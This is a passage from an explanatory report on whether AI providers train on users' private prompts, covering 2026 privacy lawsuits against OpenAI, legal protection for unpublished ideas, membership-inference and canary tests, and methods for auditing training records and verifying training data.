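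Under the CCPA, since 2025, an AI system that can output personal information can also count as containing it. A California resident could therefore argue that her deletion request covers a model that repeats details from her chat. She would not have this argument if training on the chat had only made the model slightly better at a general skill, such as proving theorems.

### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

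Several US lawsuits may clarify what counts as consent. In one, a ChatGPT user claims that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI asked a federal court in Southern California to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that "she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy", which mention that third parties may receive prompts. The judge had not yet ruled on the request in late August 2026.

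If the judge accepts this argument, providers could also use it to defend training, which their terms mention too. The argument contrasts with the EDPB's view that a privacy policy alone does not establish what users expect. American courts often accept terms as consent, but they usually ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms and whether those terms clearly cover what the company did.

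The second case, a proposed class action that two ChatGPT users filed in mid-September 2026, concerns human review. They filed it around the time of the reports on Project Lily. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. OpenAI's help page discloses the practice, but the users will probably argue that hardly anyone reads it. The case has only just begun, and a judge has to approve a class before the case can proceed on behalf of other users.

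*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in Northern California on October 13, 2026, is the lawsuit most directly about training. A mother is suing on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) explains her argument that California law makes ChatGPT's terms void for minors. Under one of the laws she cites, a child's claim to have a parent's consent does not count as consent. She argues that OpenAI therefore had no valid permission to take children's data and train on it. The proposed class includes everyone in the United States who accepted the terms while under 18 and then used ChatGPT, whatever age they entered.

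OpenAI had not answered the complaint when it became public. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI accepts the need for parental consent and believes its terms permit it to use the data. If the court agreed that the terms were void, OpenAI would lose both its contractual permission to train on any of these children's chats and the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

The family wants a share of OpenAI, or its cash value, in proportion to the number of tokens each child contributed. They compare OpenAI to someone who steals grapes, makes wine from them and then has to pay for the wine. The comparison makes sense, but tokens are a poor measure of what a chat is worth for training, because a teenager's long role-play would earn far more than a short, original proof.

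Eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI the next day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users, Bot Mutiny reports.

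These cases are about privacy and who can agree to the terms. They would not settle whether a provider may take an adult's unpublished idea.

### Who protects an unpublished idea

Suppose the mathematician's lemma is new and the provider turns it into a practice task. She might try to rely on privacy law, copyright or trade-secret law, each of which protects something slightly different.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and way of thinking. Her draft and her replies to the assistant probably qualify for the same reason, at least while someone can link them to her. If so, she could object to training or ask for erasure. But privacy law protects her connection to the text and doesn't give her ownership of the lemma. If the provider keeps only the mathematical statement,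 with no realistic way to trace it to her, privacy law gives her little protection.

Copyright protects her draft as soon as she writes it, even if she never publishes it. It covers her wording and the way she presents the argument, but not the argument itself. US copyright law excludes any "idea, procedure, process" or discovery, and TRIPS, an international agreement on intellectual property, specifically excludes mathematical concepts. A provider that copies her draft into a fine-tuning dataset is therefore copying a protected work, but one that writes her lemma in Lean probably isn't, because there are few ways to state a mathematical fact formally.

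The provider's terms may already give it permission to train on a user's draft. Without permission, the provider could argue in a US court that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Two federal judges ruled for AI companies on this point in 2025, but those cases involved published books. Courts are usually less willing to excuse copying unpublished work.

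Trade-secret law protects ideas, including formulas and methods. In both the US and the EU, the information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lemma in pure mathematics could fail the second condition, since its main value to the author is the credit for publishing it. A new method for pricing insurance or compressing video would be more likely to meet it.

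Secrecy is a greater obstacle for anyone using a personal account. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that people lose a trade secret if they disclose it to others who have no duty to keep it confidential. A user who pastes a method into a chatbot whose terms allow training and human review will struggle to argue that she took reasonable care to keep it secret. If one member of a research group pastes in a joint idea, the others may lose their protection too. An account with training switched off is safer, although its terms may still let staff read chats for safety reasons. A business account with a confidentiality clause offers much stronger protection than either.

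The invoicing company from the earlier example is in a stronger position than the mathematician on most points:

| Law | New lemma in a personal account | Private code in a business account |
|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | Probably covers the session while someone can link it to her | Covers information about the programmer and customers |
| Copyright | Protects her wording, not the lemma | Protects the code, not the rounding rule |
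| Trade-secret law | Doubtful, especially with training switched on | Likely to help with code or methods of real commercial value |
| Contract | Depends on the terms and her settings | Usually forbids training by default |

The parties to a contract can agree to protect an idea that no other law would. A useful contract would forbid training, testing and the creation of derived tasks, since a promise not to "train" may still allow a provider to use the session as a test item. It would also require confidentiality and set a penalty for violations, because the financial loss from a leaked lemma is almost impossible to calculate.

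Standard consumer terms offer much less protection and may limit the damages the provider owes. But they still contain promises, such as OpenAI's promise not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. If the provider broke that promise, the mathematician could sue for breach of contract without showing that she owned the lemma, though she would need evidence that the provider had trained on her session.

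## How to test a model for signs of private prompts

The mathematician could look for that evidence by prompting the model, which anyone with an account can do. Whether she finds any depends largely on how the provider used her session.

### What training leaves behind

The most obvious trace is memorised text. The fine-tuning study *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) counts a passage as memorised if it was in the fine-tuning data and some prompt makes the model produce it. If a provider fine-tuned a model on the mathematician's draft, she might type the first half of an unusual sentence from it and the model might produce the second half.

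Later training can hide memorised text without removing it. *Memorization* (2025) tested how much of several books Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, could reproduce. The version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost nothing. After further fine-tuning on at least 500 samples, it reproduced about 90% of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but it still did not reproduce four of the other books.

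Training on a text can also raise the probability a model gives it without making the model recite it, so a model that can't recite the mathematician's draft may still have trained on it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that their test most strongly identified as training data. The model had trained on 713 of them, but the researchers could not realistically extract any, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

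Training can also improve a skill or make a certain approach more likely without leaving any text to recover. This is the most likely result if the provider used her lemma only as a practice task.

### RL leaves fainter traces than fine-tuning

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on the same 64 mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the reference solutions. RL rewarded it for correct final answers, with a small bonus for formatting, and never used the reference solutions. The researchers then tried to distinguish the 64 problems from 64 unused ones by the probability the model assigned to each reference solution.

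The results are reported as AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training item higher than a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 |
| RL, similar exposure to one pass | 0.493 |
| RL, similar exposure to two passes | 0.494 |

RL raised the model's success rate from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had practised and lowered it from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. But the reference solutions became less probable by about the same amount for both groups, so a tester could not tell from their probabilities which problems the model had practised.

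Older work on RL from human feedback is consistent with this. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found no demonstrable case in which a code model had memorised the examples its reward was based on. A survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), reports that text memorised during fine-tuning often survives later RL. If the provider fine-tuned the model on the mathematician's draft first, RL would probably not erase it.

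If the provider used only her lemma, as a Lean task, a search for her sentences would almost certainly find nothing. A later model fine-tuned on the first model's proofs might memorise those proofs, but she wouldn't know what to search for because she has never seen them.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The tester first chooses a test statistic, a number calculated from the model's response to the text. A common choice is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds the text. For a text of *L* tokens,

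perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × the sum of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. Another statistic, Min-K%, looks only at the least predictable tokens, because any model can predict the common ones.

The tester then sets a threshold and flags every text that passes it. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that are flagged. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

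Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them, so stronger tests compare the model's score with a baseline. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the best-known method, LiRA. The tester trains dozens of similar models, some with the text and some without it, and measures how well each predicts the text. Suppose the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better) is 2.2 for models trained on the mathematician's draft and 2.4 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the provider's model scores 2.1, that score is about 55 times as likely for a model trained on the draft as for one that was not.

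Nobody outside the provider can train dozens of copies of a leading assistant. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) considers an auditor who has only one finished model and can't train others for comparison.

### Results on large models

Hayes and colleagues note that several early tests often did little better than guessing in fair comparisons. Their earlier AUCs of about 0.8 came from comparing texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it, so the tests could score well by detecting newer subjects and language.

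To find out whether better tests would help, they ran LiRA on a much larger scale, training more than 4,000 comparison models with up to a billion weights each. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models with the usual single pass through the data, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. Ten passes raised the AUC for a smaller model to 0.797, and texts from late in training were generally easier to detect. A private session used for fine-tuning should therefore be easier to detect than a web page from pre-training, because fine-tuning comes later and often repeats its examples.

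These models were tiny by current standards. Even so, the result suggests that the task is difficult for an outsider, who has to use weaker tests. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also found that researchers had overstated LiRA's accuracy. It describes LiRA as better for ranking suspicious texts than for picking out a few with confidence.

Access to the model's weights helps somewhat. Yin, Morris and colleagues use RL to train a copy of the model to reconstruct a suspected text, expecting it to do better on texts it has already seen (*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, 2026). Their method beat the next best by 10.7% on average. Dai and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open model whose post-training data includes conversations from WildChat. Using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes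 while processing text), they could distinguish those conversations from unused ones with an AUC of only about 0.6.

### Tests designed for RL

RL tends to make a model's answers to a practised problem more alike. Min-kNN Distance, a test by Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measures this from the answers alone:

1. Ask the model the same question 32 times.
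2. For each pair of answers, count the edits needed to turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer answer.
3. Find each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the model practised on the question.

The test still worked when the researchers rephrased the questions, with the AUC falling only from 0.72 to 0.71. It reached 0.76 on a model that had not itself been trained with RL but had learned from another model's traces. The AUC was lower on code (0.69) than on mathematics (0.80).

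*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-Critique, in which a tester asks the model for a solution, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls in a similar pattern both times, it may be stuck on a reasoning path that training rewarded. Two other tests look inside the model. DIBA, from *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares the model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measures how the model's activations change when a tester removes key information from a question.

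| Test | What the tester needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Min-kNN Distance | Many answers to the same question | 0.57 to 0.80 on eight models, average 0.70 |
| Self-Critique | Answers, with probabilities for the likeliest tokens | Averages of 0.70 and 0.64 on two models |
| DIBA | The model's token probabilities, the version from before RL, and a grader | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| LaRA | The model's activations | 0.80 at best |

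These figures are probably optimistic. When Zhang, Yue and colleagues ran Self-Critique on their own eight models, it averaged only 0.51. Liu and colleagues trained their models for up to 60 passes over the same problems, whereas Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, and early in training DIBA did little better than guessing. In some comparisons, the training problems and unused problems also came from different sources, so a test could partly be detecting the difference between the sources.

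DIBA worked best on problems that the model was still learning to solve, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.94, and barely worked on those the model could always solve. It may therefore be somewhat more useful to people who bring hard problems. But DIBA also wrongly flagged some easy problems on which the model had improved through training on other problems.

Even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms when few sessions are used for training. At its best, LaRA found 46% of the training problems while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Suppose a provider trained on 100 of 10,000 sessions. A test this accurate would flag 46 of those 100 and 495 of the rest, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. For this reason, researchers now usually report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, as *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains. At a false-positive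 rate of 0.1%, DIBA found between 7% and 15% of the training problems. If the provider had trained with differential privacy, the guarantee would limit how well any such test could work.

### Why a high score does not prove use

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests can't support an accusation against the maker of a commercial model. The accuser would have to show how often a model trained without the text would get the same score. Measuring that would require retraining the model without the text, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the training.

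Testers usually try to estimate the false-positive rate from other texts that they know the model never saw. But newer texts differ from older ones, and an author's unpublished drafts differ from the finished version. A model may assign a higher probability to the finished version simply because it is better written.

Comparing a text with random alternatives can also give a false result once the text has been published. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". They also suppose that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. Comparing the two names would therefore wrongly suggest that it was trained on the books.

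The mathematician has an advantage while her lemma stays private, because nobody else can write about it. Once she gives a talk or posts the paper, a later model could learn the lemma from other people's work, so she should run any test before she publishes, if a suitable model is available by then.

Tests also often flag texts that merely resemble the training data, as *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found. The paper describes an auditor who presents a test result in court, where the accused company discredits it by showing how the test performs on similar material. The provider could make the same defence if a published paper contains a lemma very similar to hers.

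*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) shows that a membership test can give valid results if the tester has documents that were definitely not in the training data and are exchangeable with the suspected ones, meaning that there was no systematic difference between the two groups before training. The test then produces a *p*-value for each suspected document, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on that document. It can also produce a list of suspicious documents while limiting the expected share of false positives in the list.

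The method needs token probabilities and some documents already known to be in or out of the training data, perhaps because the developer has confirmed it. A user with one valuable draft has no such comparison group, but she can create one in advance by choosing part of her text at random.

### Planting a canary

A canary is a unique, randomly chosen text planted in data so that its later appearance in a model shows that someone used the data. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept canaries as sound evidence because the random choice makes the false-positive rate known. The mathematician could use one like this:

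1. She makes a list of 1,000 equally plausible names for a condition in her proof, by combining ten first words, ten second words and ten third words.
2. A random number generator chooses one. She gives the dated list and the choice to someone independent, so that nobody can later accuse her of picking the name that suited her.
3. She uses the chosen name in her session with the assistant and nowhere else.
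4. When a new model comes out, she puts all 1,000 names into the same sentence and ranks them by how probable the model finds each one.

If the model did not train on her session, the random choice had no influence on it. The model will still prefer some names to others, but her name is no more likely to be among its favourites than any of the rest. The chance that it comes first is one in 1,000, and the chance that it comes in the top ten is one in 100. In general, with *N* candidates,

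chance of a rank of *k* or better ≤ *k*/*N*

The tester doesn't need to know anything about the model's training data. A poor test statistic might cause her to miss that the model was trained on private prompts, but it can't increase the risk of a false accusation.

That one in 1,000 is the chance that a single test puts her name first by luck. It is not the probability that the provider is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence. If she tests ten models and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one puts her name first by luck can be as high as 1%. She should decide which models to test, and how, before she sees any results.

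#### Using several canaries

Two canaries from separate lists of 1,000 would both come first by chance only once in a million. But a weak trace may not push any canary to first place, so counting moderately high ranks works better. If she plants ten canaries, each from its own list, she would expect one to reach the top 100 by chance. The chance of five or more doing so is about one in 600, so five would be strong evidence even if none of them came first.

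The invoicing company could use an even simpler test with its private code. *RepoMark* (2025), a paper on detecting the use of code, describes a method in which the owner makes two slightly different versions of each file, releases one at random and keeps the other secret. A model that never trained on the code should prefer the released version about half the time. With 20 files, it would do so for 16 or more by chance only 0.6% of the time. With 200 files, a smaller majority is enough, since the chance of it preferring the released version for 120 or more is about 0.3%.

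The company would have to show the assistant only the released versions and keep the others out of every cloud service. The versions would also have to differ only in harmless ways, such as the name of a variable or the order of two independent steps.

#### How much a model has to see

Canaries work best when they appear many times in the training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) could reliably detect random-looking codes in the training data of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, if the codes appeared at least 90 times. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes how a developer can study this effect in its own models. The researchers planted 800 canaries in fine-tuning data, repeated them at six rates and kept another 1,000 out of training for comparison.

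Marks spread through a set of documents can be easier to detect after fine-tuning. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) hid pairs of invisible characters in documents, then checked whether the first half of a pair made the model produce the second. They detected 96.7% of the marked sources with no false positives when the marked documents made up 4% of the total. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) made small edits so that random pairs of words occurred together more often. They could detect the pattern from the model's writing alone, even when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data.

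If a provider fine-tuned on a million conversations, 4% would be 40,000, far more than a single user would contribute. These methods are more realistic for a large company or a group of users who pool their efforts.

#### Canaries for RL

In *Behavioral Canaries*, a Google study, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tried to plant a habit in a model instead of a text. They put a rare marker in some documents, had the model include an odd feature, such as a short string of emojis, in its replies to those documents, and rated those replies higher. If a provider used the documents, replies and ratings for RL, the model should later be more likely to produce the feature when the marker appears.

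Researchers trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half with the documents and half without them, as a provider that kept its promises would do. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the test detected 67% of the models trained with the documents on one task and 60% on the other. A 10% risk of a false accusation is too high for a lawsuit, but an auditor could reduce it by choosing the marker and the habit at random from a long list and using the rank test.

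The canaries made up 1% of the training data. Chen and colleagues think a determined auditor could reach that share because some published RL datasets contain only 31,000 to 144,000 examples, so 1% would be about 300 to 1,400 conversations. Their estimate assumes the provider doesn't filter out the canaries, and it looks optimistic for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

A canary that relies on the feedback button can't test whether OpenAI respects opt-outs, because clicking the button overrides the opt-out for that conversation.

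### Obstacles with a closed model

The rank test is easiest when the tester can see the probability the model assigns to any text. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google offer some token probabilities through their APIs, but this varies by model, and the probabilities usually cover only text that the model writes. Without the probabilities she needs, the mathematician would have to ask the model for many answers and count how often her chosen name appears. Even if training raised the chance of that name from one in a million to one in 10,000, she would need about 10,000 answers to see it once. She could instead show the model short lists of candidate names in random order and ask which fits best.

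The canary also has to survive the provider's filters. A random string of letters and digits looks like a password, which OpenAI's Privacy Filter is designed to mask. If a canary is repeated 90 times, the provider may remove the duplicates. An invented but natural-sounding name is more likely to survive, although a model trained on many similar names may learn it less distinctly.

Where the canary appears in the conversation also matters. Supervised fine-tuning often teaches the model to produce only the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context, so a canary that appears only in the mathematician's messages might leave almost no trace. She can get around this by asking the assistant to use the name in its answers.

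Converting her lemma into a Lean task would probably remove any names. She could instead vary the mathematics, for example by randomly choosing one of 1,000 equally difficult versions of a problem that differ only in a constant, and asking about that one. Later she could run Min-kNN Distance on all 1,000 and see where her version ranks. This would need 32,000 answers, and it might fail because training on one version could help the model equally with the others. The idea combines two published methods but is itself untested.

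She also has to test from a new account with memory off, so that the model can't look up the canary in her earlier chats. Each test sends the canary to the provider again, so she should submit every candidate equally often and use a new list when she tests the next model.

Finally, she can test only models she can use. The provider might have trained an internal model on her session and never released it, or withdrawn the model before she tested it. A public model that learned from the internal one might show weaker traces or none. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the provider did not train on her session. A successful canary shows that her text reached the training data, but an investigator would need the provider's records to establish who put it there and whether the provider broke its terms.

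### When a later model produces a similar proof

Most people who suspect a provider will have noticed that a newer model produces something very like their own work, and will not have planted a canary beforehand. How strongly this suggests that the model was trained on their prompts depends on how likely it was to produce the same thing anyway.

Take the conjecture about choosing *n* + 1 numbers from 1 to 2*n*. The proof that compares their odd parts is short and natural, so a good model might find it in 80% of attempts without training on the mathematician's session, and in 90% after training on it. A matching proof would then be only 1.1 times as likely if the provider had used her session, which is almost no evidence. Suppose instead that her proof contains an unnecessary constant of 17, which a model would choose once in 1,000 attempts without her session and once in ten with it. A match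 would then be 100 times as likely if the provider had used her work. (These figures are only illustrations.)

Shared mistakes, unusual notation and unneeded steps are therefore better evidence than a shared main idea, and long passages of identical wording are better still. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest looking for at least 50 tokens of hard-to-guess text that the model produces in response to a short prompt that doesn't contain it. A long formal proof in Lean may still fail this standard, because many of its lines follow a set pattern.

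People and models also reach the same idea independently because they start from the same papers. Mathematicians often work on a problem after recent results make it easier to approach, and a model trained on those results may find the same method. The idea could also have entered the training data through a co-author's talk or another group's preprint.

Coincidences are common when many people are looking for them. About 1.3 million people discuss advanced science and mathematics with OpenAI's models in a week. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of seeing a striking match to their own work by luck, about 13 would see one. Those 13 would be the most likely to complain, and each would find the match hard to account for.

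The mathematician can check some of these alternatives herself. She can ask the new model for the proof many times, without revealing her approach, and record how often it uses her idea. She can then repeat the test on a model released before her session and on a competitor's model that never received her work. If they produce the same proof about as often as the new model does, independent discovery is the better explanation. If only the new model produces it, her suspicion is more reasonable, although the new model may simply be better at mathematics.

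## How to audit a provider's training records

Outside tests can make the mathematician suspicious, but only the provider's records can show where a training task came from. An auditor with access to those records would start with her session and trace it forward to every model trained on it.

In the earlier example, she finished her proof on May 3 with training switched on, the provider made a Lean task from her fourth lemma on May 12, and she opted out and deleted the chat on June 10. Suppose she complains on June 24 and the provider agrees to an audit. The findings might look like this (the counts are invented):

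| Step | Finding | What this rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the logs on June 25 | Her deleted chat still exists | Later deletions | Anything the provider had already deleted |
| Find her sessions and settings | 12 sessions, 9 of them open to training, including May 3 | A breach of her training setting on May 3 | Whether a co-author sent the same lemma |
| Follow the filters | 1 of the 9 is in the batch of May 10 | Use of the other 8 through that batch | Exports by other teams |
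| Search for copies | 40 of 80,000 mathematics tasks look similar, and 2 state her lemma | Word-for-word copies in those tasks | Rewritten versions that the search missed |
| List the training runs | 1 RL run and 1 fine-tuning run | Runs that never loaded the task or its traces | Runs missing from the provider's list |
| Retrain without the task | Too small a difference to measure | A large effect on the model | A small one |

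### Finding the session

The provider first has to be ordered to stop deleting records. The order should cover chats, old versions of datasets, task files, saved copies of the model, access logs and the history of the user's settings, because the auditor needs all of them. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, so an audit that began in August might find only material derived from the chat, and the user would have to supply her own copy of the draft.

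Freezing the logs doesn't prove that they were complete beforehand. The auditor can check for gaps by comparing records from systems that different teams run. If usage records show 12 sessions from a user's account but the session store holds 11, the provider has to explain the missing one.

The auditor then checks which terms and settings applied on the date of each session, including any exception such as a click on the feedback button. This determines what kind of complaint she has. The provider's terms allowed it to train on the May 3 session, but if it trained on a session from after June 10, it probably broke its promise.

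### Where de-identification breaks the trail

The provider's filtering software should record which sessions entered each batch and which ones each filter removed. But other teams may use the same sessions to train a reward model, build a simulated user or collect test items, so the auditor also needs access logs that list every process that read the session store.

In the example, software removes her name and the session's identifier on May 11. A search for her account then finds nothing in any dataset, and an engineer could honestly report that the provider holds no training data linked to her.

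The auditor can get around this if the list of inputs survives. The list shows that her session was one of 4,000 in the May 10 batch, so the auditor searches those de-identified sessions for passages from her draft. Masking may have changed names and places, but the mathematics should still match. If the provider has destroyed both the list and the original chat, a match shows only that someone, possibly her co-author, sent the text.

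### Searching for disguised copies

The Lean task contains none of her sentences, so the auditor also has to search by meaning. Embeddings can find the 40 most similar tasks, but a mathematician has to read them to decide whether any express the same idea. Lean is little help with this, because any two statements provable in it imply each other.

One of the two tasks that state her lemma dates from May 12. The provider made the other from a textbook in March, so it can't have come from her session. The model could have trained on the lemma through that textbook task, which weakens any claim that a similar proof must have come from her work.

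Before trusting a search that finds nothing, the auditor should measure how many tasks the search misses. The provider could supply 100 sessions that it knows became tasks. If the search finds 80 of those tasks, it misses about one in five, and the auditor should report that miss rate with the result.

### Listing the models

Each training run should have a record of the dataset versions it loaded. In the example, the RL run used the lemma in the 400th of its 1,000 updates. If the run saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every 100 updates, seven of the ten checkpoints were saved after the model trained on the lemma. The auditor also has to list the second model, which learned from the first one's proofs, and any later models that learned from either.

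The main danger is that a training run is missing from the list. The auditor can check for this by comparing the list with the records of computing jobs. This works best for large runs, which are hard to hide from the people who pay for the chips. A small fine-tuning run is much easier to overlook.

By this point, the auditor can say whether the provider used her session, but it is much harder to determine whether the session affected the model.

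### Would the model be different without her lemma?

The direct test is to repeat the training from a point before update 400, leaving out the lemma, and compare the two models. One repeat isn't enough, because training is partly random. If the original model proves the lemma in 30 of 64 attempts, and three models retrained without it do so in 22, 27 and 33, the results don't show that the lemma helped.

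*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates the problem using a small network trained on data about concrete. The effect of removing one example was too small to distinguish from noise until the researchers averaged over a very large number of retrained networks, which nobody will do with a leading assistant to detect the effect of one lemma.

Influence functions try to estimate the effect without retraining. For a training record *z* and a later question *q*,

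influence ≈ ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *L* is the model's loss. The two gradients, ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*), show how the loss on each text changes as the weights change. The matrix *H* measures how firmly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place. A large positive result suggests that the model would do worse on *q* without *z*. Calculating *H*⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

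Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that taught it a particular fact or point of grammar, then checked whether each one picked out those sentences. The flagged records were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammar in question. The paper also cites work on larger models in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods can rate the same example as critical in one run and irrelevant in the next because of randomness in training.

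RL is harder still, because removing one attempt also changes which attempts the model makes afterwards. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows an attempt's influence through later rounds of training. On two simulated movement tasks, its estimates correlated only about 0.2 with the results of actual retraining. That was better than the older method used for comparison, but far too weak to support a claim about one lemma.

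*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to prepare during training so that someone can later predict how the model would have behaved without chosen data. The experiments used only a tiny model, and the provider would have to store the equivalent of many models. For now, an audit can show whether prompts were used in training far more reliably than it can show how they affected the model.

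### Records that are hard to rewrite

So far the auditor has relied on files that the provider could have edited. Fingerprints, or hashes, like those that Google publishes for its Private AI Compute programs make it harder to edit the files unnoticed. A provider can calculate a hash for every training record, combine these into one hash for the whole dataset, sign it and deposit it with an outsider. If the provider later removes the lemma task, the dataset no longer matches the deposited hash. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes having the trainer sign the data used at each step, so that the trainer can't later deny using it.

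A fingerprint deposited on May 15 would show that the task was in the dataset by that date, but not that a model was trained on that dataset, or only on it. To verify what the model was trained on, the auditor needs a proof of training data, a procedure in which the provider commits to its data and a verifier rechecks parts of the training run.

### How a proof of training data works

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe one version:

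1. The provider hashes all its training records and uses the hashes, together with a random number, to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one record would change both.
2. It trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
3. It gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits the records that the model supposedly saw just before it.
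5. The verifier retrains a few suspicious or randomly chosen segments and compares the resulting weights with the provider's.

The fourth step works because a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. For a record *d* and weights *W*, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on unused texts − loss on *d*

If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on *d* is 2.9, the score is 0.3. The score normally jumps in the checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then fades. Invented checkpoints would lack this pattern.

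Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. When they checked 1% of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining segments takes more computing on top of that, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce them.

The method is weak against undeclared data, because the verifier can't run the memorisation test on a record that the provider left out. In the experiments, retraining a segment revealed additions even when the extra text was only 5% of the segment and came from a different source. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments would go undetected, and one mathematician's lemma is much less than that.

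The method also doesn't cover RL, because the model generates its attempts during training, so they can't determine the starting weights. A provider could still sign its list of practice tasks in advance. Fine-tuning raises another problem because it starts from an existing model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and on the declared data afterwards, so the proof has to cover all training from the start.

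#### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that lets a provider be audited without handing over a full set of checkpoints. At every update, the software adds a signed entry to a log, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. Each entry has to match the next, so nobody can remove an update without breaking the chain. The software also replays about 1% of updates, chosen at random, to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. A verifier can then check whether a given text was in the training data, or confirm that it was not.

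If a provider falsifies *k* updates and the software replays each one with a probability of 1%, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99^*k*

Replaying a random 1% of updates gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one if 300 are false, but only a 1% chance if a single one is. Replaying more would improve the odds but take more computation. At the 1% rate, recording made training take up to 1.19 times as long for a model with two billion weights, the largest tested. The tests used ordinary next-word training, not reinforcement learning. The practical form of the system also assumes that the provider can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, which is doubtful if the company has strong engineers.

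#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

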